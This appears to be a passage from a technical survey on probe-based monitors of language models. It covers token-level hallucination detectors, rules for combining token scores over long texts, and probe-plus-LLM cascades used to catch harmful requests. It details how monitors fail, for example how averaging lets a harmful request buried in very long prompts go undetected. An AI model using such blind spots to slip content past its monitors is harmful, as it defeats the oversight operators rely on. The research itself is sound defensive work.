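| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
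| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

HealthBench is the closest of these to the velmorane case, and the probes did as well on it as on LongFact, although their training included no HealthBench questions. Asking a model whether a sentence from its own long answer contained a hallucination worked much worse, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68.

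These scores still leave many errors undetected. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the probe with adapters catches 71% of false entities on HealthBench. If the velmorane answer contains 60 names, doses and dates, and only the dose is wrong, the monitor has roughly a 71% chance of catching it and will also flag about six correct entities.

A monitor in use could raise more false alarms than it did in the test, because on long answers the AUROC compares only the entities that Claude marked. A working monitor has no such marks, so it would have to respond to a high score on any token, including the hundreds that the test leaves out. By the end of training, when ω is 1, the loss excludes those tokens too. The MATH result is somewhat reassuring, because there the researchers took the highest score in the entire solution.

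Adapters also change what the model writes. With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised this to 53% and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. An operator can also leave the chatbot unchanged and run its text through a second model with the probe attached. Probes applied to another model's answers usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of probes applied to their own model's answers, so this could work when the operator can't access the chatbot's hidden states, though it requires running the second model.

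Short answers are much easier to label for training, because a reference answer supplies the label. But on LongFact, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of how many examples they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. One likely reason is that a short answer has a single labelled span, so it provides little training in distinguishing one false detail from many true ones nearby.

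Because the probe runs while the model writes, a monitor can also stop the model partway through an answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They replaced the answer with "I don't know" once any token scored above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those rose from 28% to 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

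A more flexible probe might do better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network and reported an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact with Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.902 for a linear probe. These numbers may be unreliable. The AUROC and accuracy columns in their results are identical to four decimal places for both probes, which suggests a copying error. At a 10% false alarm rate, the neural network caught 70% of errors, only slightly more than the linear probe's 69%. Obeso and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 from a linear probe on the same model and prompt set.

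### How good the labels are

A person checked 50 of Claude's labels and agreed with 84% of them. With so few labels, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. For a larger test, the researchers had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. The labelling pipeline found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities.

Claude correctly labeled every span it marked that contained a planted error, so the 175 misses were all errors it never marked. Missed errors do limited harm in training, where unmarked tokens have little weight, but they are also missing from the test, so a probe is not penalized for overlooking them.

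The wrongly flagged entities may matter more. If one in ten entities is false, 1,000 entities would yield about 81 correct error labels and 142 incorrect ones at these rates. Obscure facts are especially likely to be mislabeled, because "lacking enough information" counts as an error. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to detect obscurity, and a monitor using it would then flag correct statements about a little-known drug like velmorane.

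### Errors without a false name or number

Some false sentences contain only real names and correct numbers. For example, "The patch acts faster than the tablet" may have the relation backwards. If the chatbot drops the "not" from the warning about blood thinners, the error also leaves no false entity to label. The chatbot can also draw a wrong conclusion from a true statement, as in "Velmorane causes bleeding in patients on blood thinners, so this patient should switch from the patch to the tablet."

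The labels from Obeso and colleagues cover part of this gap. They prompt Claude to judge each entity in its context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counts as false. Claude also sometimes marks a whole clause, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". But half of the spans are five tokens or shorter, and the entities listed in the prompt are people, places, dates, quantities and the like, which don't include a missing "not". The result on MATH suggests that the probe still detects some reasoning errors.

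Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, label reasoning errors directly. Four language models read each mathematical solution and copy out the passages they flag as wrong. A program finds the corresponding tokens and gives each token a label between 0 and 1, using a weighted average of the four models' annotations. The researchers then train small Qwen3 models to predict these labels from the text. The resulting detector, TokenHD, needs neither the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution nor a division of the solution into steps.

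To test it, they compared the flagged tokens with those that GPT-5 and o3 labeled wrong. On flawed solutions to the 500 problems in Math-500, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 64 out of 100. The same model scored 10 before training, and QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55. The small detector also flagged 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. Increasing the detector to 8 billion parameters barely changed its F1 on this test but cut the false flags to 1.3%.

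### Finding claims and scoring them together

A false relation belongs to a whole phrase, so a single token is an awkward unit for scoring it. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents SpanUQ, a method that finds the phrases that make claims and scores each one in one pass over the hidden states. Each of its 32 slots can propose a span by predicting where it starts and ends, whether it is a real claim and how uncertain it is. The slots work in parallel and their spans may overlap, so "velmorane tablets" can belong to two claims.

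The training labels come from the model's own inconsistency. The model writes one main answer and 20 random alternatives. A judge splits the main answer into claims and checks whether each alternative supports a claim, contradicts it or does not mention it:

u = contradicting alternatives / (supporting + contradicting alternatives)

If six alternatives give 40 mg, nine give 4 mg and five leave out the dose, u is 9/15, or 0.6. SpanUQ learns to predict u from the main answer alone, so it needs the 20 alternatives only for training.

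Across five models, SpanUQ separated claims with u of at least 0.5 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.944. On Qwen3-14B it scored 0.939, compared with 0.881 for a simpler neural probe given the correct span boundaries. SpanUQ found 97% of the labelled spans, and 86% of its proposals matched one, for an F1 of 0.910. A proposal counted as a match if its overlap with a labelled span was at least 30% of their combined text, so the boundaries could be quite inexact.

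These AUROCs are not comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, because u measures consistency rather than truth. Like IUQ, SpanUQ therefore misses a false dose that the model gives every time. It also makes the opposite error, as people judged 22% of the high-u spans to be correct. The scores are still useful. In a sample that people had checked, 18.6% of the spans were false, and setting aside the fifth that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain reduced the share among the rest to 10.5%.

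The design has two further drawbacks for monitoring long answers. The answers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contain about 15 spans on average, while the velmorane answer has about 200 claims, far more than SpanUQ's 32 slots can hold, so an operator would have to feed it in pieces. SpanUQ also predicts positions as fractions of the text's length, so it has to wait until a piece is complete and cannot raise the alarm at "40".

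### Training with one label per answer

Labelling the parts of an answer takes a lot of work, which multiple-instance learning avoids. Like the probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, it treats a text as a bag of tokens, but here the bag is a whole answer with a single label. It assumes that a wrong answer contains at least a few bad tokens and a correct answer contains none. Training raises the highest token scores in wrong answers and lowers them in correct ones. A word such as "dose" occurs in both, so training penalises a high score on it whenever the answer is correct. A token can keep a high score if its hidden state looks different in wrong answers.

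Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply it to answers with a detector called HaMI. For one wrong and one correct answer, the main part of its loss is:

L = 1 − (mean of the k highest scores in the wrong answer) + (mean of the k highest scores in the correct answer)

If the means are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 0.4. k is a tenth of the answer's length, rounded down, plus one. A second term penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens, so a peak spreads over the tokens around the error. By contrast, the span-maximum loss of Obeso and colleagues lets a single token stand out.

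HaMI's advantage is small on short answers. In four comparisons where answers averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, it beat a detector fixed at the last token by 0.7 to 3.0 AUROC points (a point is 0.01) and one fixed at the first token by 4 to 6 points. The full version that produced these results also uses the agreement among several sampled answers, which takes more computation. Without the agreement measure, its AUROC on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.897 to 0.854.

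A longer answer has more places that a detector can miss. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares several detectors on LongFact answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The paper's own detector turns each token's hidden state into 256 learned features, takes each feature's highest value across the answer, and computes one score from those 256 maxima. It can therefore combine evidence from different tokens before scoring, whereas HaMI scores tokens first and then combines the scores.

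| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Neural network at a fixed token (SAPLMA) | 0.742 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| HaMI, without sampled answers | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Average of each feature | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

Taking the maximum beat the two fixed-position detectors by 6.8 to 21.8 points, but by an average of only 1.0 to 4.8 points on the four sets of short questions in the same study. All three methods that pool over tokens beat both fixed positions with every model, which is better evidence for reading the whole answer than the success of any one formula.

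The size of the gain is much less certain. The training data contained only 69 wrong answers from Mistral and 35 from the 70B model. GPT-5 mini labeled the answers without web search or reference answers. It found errors in just 5% of the 70B model's test answers, which averaged nearly a thousand tokens, so it probably missed many. On the 70B model, HaMI was within half a point of the best method. Fujikawa and Sato caution that the prompts and the share of wrong answers changed along with the length, so the longer answers alone may not explain the larger gap.

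GPT-5 mini judged 89% of the 8B model's long test answers to be wrong, and even averaging each feature beat HaMI for this model. Errors may have been so common in these answers that a detector did not need to find a rare bad token. If nearly every long answer contains some mistake, a single label per answer also does little to identify the dangerous ones.

A good score for the whole answer also doesn't show a pharmacist where to look. The 256 maxima may come from many different tokens, and Fujikawa and Sato leave locating individual errors to future work. HaMI scores each token, but its rule for k suits short answers better. On the velmorane answer of about 1,100 tokens, it would average the 111 highest scores, so "40" would have less than 1% of the weight.

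## Combining token scores into one verdict on a long text

A detector that scores every token produces about 1,100 numbers for the forty-sentence velmorane answer. The monitor uses a formula, called the aggregation rule, to turn these numbers into a single decision about whether to raise the alarm. Several rules work about equally well on texts of a few hundred tokens. On very long texts, some rules lose evidence that the detector found, and others raise the alarm on many harmless texts.

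### Seven rules

Call the score at token i zᵢ. This is w · hᵢ + b, the probe's raw output before the squeezing function σ. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and in the examples below the monitor raises the alarm when the combined score is above 0. For a text of n tokens, the common rules are:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Last token | zₙ |
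| Maximum | the highest zᵢ |
| Softmax | Σ aᵢzᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) |
| Attention | Σ aᵢ(u · hᵢ), where aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) |
| Exponential moving average | the highest Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = αzᵢ + (1 − α)Eᵢ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average of m neighbouring scores |

The softmax rule is a weighted average in which higher scores get more weight. It behaves like the mean when the temperature T is high and like the maximum when T is low.

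An attention probe uses one learned vector, q, to calculate each token's weight and another, u, to calculate its score. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" scores as high-stakes, but most of the weight falls on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classes the text as low-stakes. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and u, and add up the results. The research group EleutherAI found that probes with more heads generally spread their attention over more of the text.

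The moving average mixes each new score with the running value. With α = 0.5, a token's influence halves with every token that follows.

Some researchers aggregate the hidden states first and score the result, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). With a linear probe, averaging the hidden states before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The order does matter when taking the maximum, because each dimension's highest value may come from a different token, as in the detector of Fujikawa and Sato.

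### How averages lose the evidence

Suppose that ten neighbouring tokens carry all the evidence of harm and score 11 each, while every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (110 − 90)/100 = 0.2, and the monitor flags the text. If the text has 10,000 tokens, the mean falls to (110 − 9,990)/10,000, or about −0.99, and the monitor doesn't flag it. The ten tokens score the same as before, but the harmless ones now outnumber them 999 to 1.

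Lowering the threshold would hardly help. A completely harmless text would average −1, only 0.012 lower, and the averages of real texts differ by far more than that.

Attention dilutes the decisive tokens too, because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose that q · h is 5 at the ten decisive tokens and 0 everywhere else, so each decisive token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The ten tokens then get 94% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 13% in one of 10,000 and 0.15% in one of a million. If u · h equals the scores above, the combined score falls from 10.3 to 0.55 and then to −0.98. Attention works on longer texts than the mean does, but it fails in the same way. For the decisive tokens to keep the same share of the weight, the gap in q · h would have to grow by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, and training on short texts does not require a probe to learn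 such a large gap.

### How the maximum multiplies false alarms

The maximum does not dilute, since extra harmless tokens cannot lower the highest score. They can raise it by accident, though. If each harmless token has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of triggering the alarm, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless text is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Suppose a monitor flags a text when any token's score crosses a threshold, and each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it. The false alarm rate is then 1% for a harmless text of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 10,000. To get back to 1% on the longer text, the operator would need a threshold that only one harmless token in a million crosses, which would also miss more of the real evidence. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so accidental triggers cluster and the false alarm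 rate probably rises somewhat more slowly with length.

The next table applies each rule to the ten decisive tokens and to a harmless text in which one stray token scores 11. The results are for T = 5, α = 0.5 and windows of ten tokens, assuming that the stray token gets the same attention as a decisive one and that every text ends harmlessly.

| Rule | Ten decisive tokens in 100 | Ten decisive tokens in 10,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
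|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Last token | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Softmax | 5.6 | −0.87 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 10.3 | 0.55 | −0.82 |
| Moving average | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Rolling mean | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.2 |

No threshold on the maximum token score separates the stray token from the real evidence, but any threshold between 0.2 and 11 on the rolling mean does so at both lengths.

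This advantage depends on the evidence covering several neighbouring tokens. The wrong dose in the velmorane answer may be the single token "40", and a ten-token window would treat it like the stray token. A detector of factual errors therefore has more reason to use a plain maximum, as the span loss of Obeso and colleagues does.

### Harmful requests in very long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into both problems while developing probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers trained most of these probes on about 3,200 texts, nearly all short prompts, and also set the alarm thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts made up mostly of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones, built similarly, contained a harmful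 request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

| Monitor | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Trained with the mean, used with the moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with the maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
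| Rolling attention-weighted means (the selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

On short prompts, all the probes missed between 8% and 14% of the harmful requests. On long prompts, the mean and attention probes missed most of them. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged more than one in eight harmless prompts. It was trained the same way as the mean probe and differed only in the rule applied at the time of use, which shows that the evidence was still there in the long prompts.

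The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

combined score = the highest value of Σ aᵢvᵢ / Σ aᵢ, with both sums over one window

Here vᵢ is the value of token i, like u · hᵢ above, except that this probe first passes each hidden state through a small neural network. Attention can still give the most informative tokens more weight, but each token is weighted against only its nine neighbours rather than a million tokens of code.

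Using the maximum can cause fewer false alarms than the 43.97% rate suggests. Another probe, trained with rolling windows and used with a maximum, flagged only 6.53% of the harmless long prompts and also missed none of the harmful ones. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Most of the monitors' miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 harmful prompts, in which case the selected probe would have missed seven and the moving average four. Kramár and colleagues also found no significant difference between the selected probe and the other leading designs trained without long prompts.

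Training on long prompts solved the problem without a new rule. The attention probe trained this way had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe (2.38% against 2.64%, weighted by the kind of error), but its training cost 22 times as much. The hidden states of so many long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

Windows seem to help only when texts in deployment are much longer than texts in training. On public datasets without this length difference, ordinary attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 and rolling attention had 0.979.

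Kramár and colleagues monitored only what users sent to the model. They did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an answer, so applying their results to generations is an inference. Dilution and chance alarms follow the same arithmetic whoever wrote the tokens. But the harmful request in these tests was surrounded by code that had little to do with harm, while a long answer usually keeps returning to its subject. The evidence in a generation may therefore be less isolated, so averaging may lose less of it.

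### Local and diffuse properties

McKenzie and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking when they trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax and the mean worked best. The last token did consistently poorly, and the maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40-token windows also did worse. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which the weaker rules mostly ignore. On one set of doctor-patient conversations, however, both maximum rules nearly matched the best probes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may indicate the stakes in those conversations.

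The two studies may disagree because they measured different kinds of property. A property is local if a few tokens settle it regardless of the harmless text around them, as with a wrong dose or a request for help with a cyberattack. A property is diffuse if the evidence is spread so thinly over the text that no single passage settles it, such as whether a patient sounds increasingly desperate over a long conversation. The maximum and the rolling window suit local properties, while averages suit diffuse ones because they add up many weak signals and cancel some of the noise.

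The studies also differ in text length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the property. McKenzie and colleagues trained on texts of roughly 20 to 200 words. Their test texts were also short, averaging about 300 tokens according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026). Averaging can dilute the evidence far less over 300 tokens than over 900,000. Neither study tested the same property at both lengths.

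Signs of high stakes can also be concentrated in one part of a text. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe could give a high-stakes request a lower score when it came with an everyday one, although the request was no less dangerous. The probe also wrongly flagged a message about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

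Other studies also find that the best rule depends on the task. EleutherAI found that the mean beat the last token on one group of datasets and lost to it on another. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that a single hidden state holds only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, so combining many positions can recover information that no single position keeps.

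A rule can also fail because it does not match the probe's training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the maximum token score did worse than the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. The researchers had trained those probes on the last token and then used them to score every token, so the result does not show how well a probe trained on all the tokens would have done. The moving average in the Gemini study was closer to its probe's training, because training with the mean involves every token.

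An operator who needs to monitor both kinds of property can compute a mean and a rolling window from the same hidden states with very little extra compute. Each rule needs its own threshold, and their false alarms add up except where both flag the same text.

### Asking for more than one piece of evidence

He and colleagues study false alarms in expert conversations about biology and chemistry. Harmless discussions in these fields contain many of the same terms as harmful requests, and a rule based on the highest token scores lets a few terms decide the verdict. In a hospital, a word such as "overdose" in a correct safety warning could cause a false alarm in the same way.

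Their method averages the scores over every stretch of 16 tokens, which gives a window score z̄ₜ ending at each token t. During training it then combines the K highest window scores:

combined score = (sum of the K highest z̄ₜ) / K, with K = 8

A harmful text must therefore have eight high-scoring windows, while in a harmless text even the eight highest window scores must stay low. However, the windows overlap in the published formula, so one extreme token can fall in up to 16 of them and produce all eight high scores. Most of the protection against a single stray token therefore comes from averaging within each window.

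A further term in training penalises uneven evidence:

penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

The weight pₜ is larger for windows with higher scores, and μ is the weighted average of the window scores. An isolated spike lies far from μ and raises the penalty. He et al. apply the penalty only to harmless texts, since a harmful conversation may contain a request in one place and a follow-up much later. Applying it to all texts mostly gave worse results.

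At a false alarm rate of 1%, they report a gain of 35.55% in the share of harmful conversations caught, compared with strong earlier probes. The gains on the chemistry tests were smaller. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false alarm rates, the score with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 78.9 to 81.0 with the eight windows, and to 81.7 with the penalty as well. Repeated training runs varied by one to three points, so it is uncertain how much the penalty itself helped that model, though the scores rose in the same order with two other models.

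On the high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues, the method did slightly better than the window-based probe it builds on but trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. That fits the distinction between local and diffuse properties, although He and colleagues attribute the result instead to the short texts and loosely defined labels. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms, because the suspicious words occur in many of their windows.

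### Verdicts while the model is still writing

A monitor that can stop a model in the middle of an answer has to produce a score at every token. Most of the rules, including the mean, the maximum, the moving average and even attention, need only a few stored numbers, which the monitor updates with each new token. A rolling mean needs the last m scores.

If any score crosses the threshold, the monitor stops the answer permanently. The user never sees the rest, and later low scores cannot undo the alarm. The verdict on the full answer therefore depends on the maximum score over time, whatever rule produces the scores, and a longer answer gives the monitor more chances to stop it by mistake.

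*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a text classifier that monitors answers in this way and uses the same maximum in training, so its prediction at each point is the highest probability so far. This improved performance, but only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. The developers therefore began by training on every token separately and gradually moved to the maximum, much as Obeso and colleagues did within spans.

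Labels cause another difficulty. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. If every token inherits the label of its answer, training pushes the scores for the shared paragraph towards one half, although nothing in it is suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this at Anthropic by weighting the loss. They average the scores over the last 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then compute:

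L = Σ wₜ BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

With τ = 1, a position that scores −4 gets about 1/3,000 the weight of one that scores 4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the opening paragraph of a harmful answer, but heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless one. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of harmful answers that got through, and combining them worked best. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

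*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tracks a score through a whole reasoning trace, using hidden states from the prompt and the trace to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for the mean and 0.925 for the maximum. The last token did worse than both the mean and the maximum in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The small gap between the mean and the maximum suggests that evidence of harm was spread across many tokens in these traces.

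The last-token score also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the verdict depended heavily on which token the monitor read. A running mean was smooth but became less responsive as the trace grew, because each new token had a smaller share. The researchers preferred a running maximum of each learned feature. The probe computes its score from all these maxima, so the score can still fall when a feature that counts against harm reaches a new maximum.

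A second classifier was trained on the shape of the whole curve, including its average, trend, variability and where it ends. In the 34 combinations of training and test data where the ordinary probe had an AUROC below 0.70, this classifier raised the AUROC by an average of 21.7 points. It added little where the ordinary probe already worked well. It also needs its own labelled examples, and it often failed to transfer between mathematics datasets.

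The useful part of the score curve depended on the task. Predictions of harm relied mostly on where the score settled, and they improved gradually as the monitor read more of the trace. Predictions of mathematical errors relied on how erratically the score moved, and they were nearly as good after the first 5% of the trace as at the end. Using a single rule for both tasks would discard information that is useful for one of them.

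### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Even a good rule leaves cases near the threshold. A cascade settles the clear ones with a cheap monitor and sends the rest to a more expensive one, usually a language model that reads the text. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

- at or below the lower threshold, the text passes
- at or above the upper threshold, the monitor raises the alarm
- between the two, Gemini decides

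Sending fewer than a tenth of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, and one version beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Sending many more prompts to Flash eventually increased the error again, because Flash then overrode correct verdicts from the probe.

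In a cascade, the low-compute monitor can raise many more false alarms than it could alone, because each one uses some computation but does not interrupt a user. When allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues catches 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe catches far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable if another monitor checks the flagged conversations.

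McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then average the probe's score with the model's. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending 40% of the conversations performed as well as running that model on all of them. Adding a small model could improve results even when that model did worse than the probe alone, presumably because the two made different mistakes. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the classes. In a real chatbot, where high-stakes conversations may be rare, the median conversation would be clearly harmless, and the operator would need another way to choose the uncertain cases. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the median rule for real use.

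Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every conversation as Claude writes and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. About 5.5% of the traffic went to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The cascade needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language model on everything. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to bypass it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems in the study.

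A cascade cannot fix a bad aggregation rule, though. With the mean, the harmful text of 10,000 tokens scored −0.99, almost the same as a harmless text. Because that score looks confident, the cascade would pass the text without running the larger model. The larger model can also miss harmful content in long texts. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the harmful long prompts, and the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55%. When the probe finds a suspicious window, the monitor can send the larger model just that window and the text around it, as long as the passage makes sense without the rest.

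## Which sentences of a reasoning trace change its outcome

Because a model can correct its own errors partway through a reasoning trace, a monitor has to determine whether the final answer would have been different without a given sentence. Researchers measure this by having the model regenerate the rest of the trace many times and counting how often each answer appears.

### Measuring influence by resampling

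Take the chatbot's trace from the velmorane example, "The box says 40, so 40 mg. Wait, that is the number of tablets. The dose is 4 mg." To measure the influence of the sentence that begins with "Wait", a researcher cuts the trace just before it and lets the model continue 100 times. The researcher then cuts the trace just after the sentence and does the same. The final answers might be:

| Continuations | 4 mg | 40 mg |
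|---|---|---|
| Cut after the sentence | 90 | 10 |
| Cut before it, and the model writes much the same sentence again | 36 | 4 |
| Cut before it, and the model writes something different | 15 | 45 |

The 40 continuations in the middle row don't show what happens without the sentence, because the model put it back. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, set such cases aside and compare the rest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

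importance = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. In the example, P is 15/60 for 4 mg and 45/60 for 40 mg, while Q is 0.9 for 4 mg and 0.1 for 40 mg. The importance is therefore 0.25 log(0.25/0.9) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.1), or about 1.19 with natural logarithms. Including the middle row would lower it to 0.49.

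The continuations after "Wait" also serve as the baseline for the next sentence, "The dose is 4 mg." If keeping this sentence raises the number of correct answers from 90 to 96, its importance is only about 0.03, even though it states the dose.

The score is unsigned, so a sentence that turns right answers into wrong ones can score as high as one that corrects a mistake. A monitor can therefore use a high score to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anything is wrong there.

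### Planning and backtracking in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They used GPT-4o to label each sentence by function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, or expressing doubt, which includes backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"). They analysed each trace only up to the point after which its answer no longer changed.

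Sentences that express planning or doubt had consistently higher importance than sentences that calculate or recall facts, and sentences that state the final answer had the lowest. Repeating the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar ranking.

Bogdan and colleagues also used two methods to examine the model's internals. One uses attention heads, the units through which the model draws on earlier tokens. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and largely on the same ones. They call these receiver heads and score each sentence by the attention it gets from them. Planning, doubt and self-checking sentences scored highest. When they switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for this behaviour, its accuracy fell from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. The difference was much smaller when they switched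 off 256 heads (49% against 53%).

The other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change at each later token. This estimates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

The three methods agree only weakly. The average correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces respectively, so they are unlikely to be chance. For blocked attention, the correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. They are still too low for a monitor to substitute one method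 for another on a single trace. Self-checking sentences, for example, attracted a lot of attention from receiver heads but had fairly low importance under resampling.

### Why a plan can outrank a result

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The share of continuations that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces the idea of converting the number to decimal first.

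The model chooses the conversion at sentence 13 and first writes "19 bits" at sentence 41, after nearly thirty sentences of routine arithmetic. Once it has made that choice, it will usually do this arithmetic and get the same result, so no single step changes the outcome much. But it could easily have done something else at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives that the model wrote at that point, and three of them led to a wrong answer.

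An older method interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. It ranks calculations highest and misses sentence 13, because at that point the trace contains the decision to convert a number but not the result.

Outside mathematics, too, a sentence that states the answer can have little effect on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the share of "yes" decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points.

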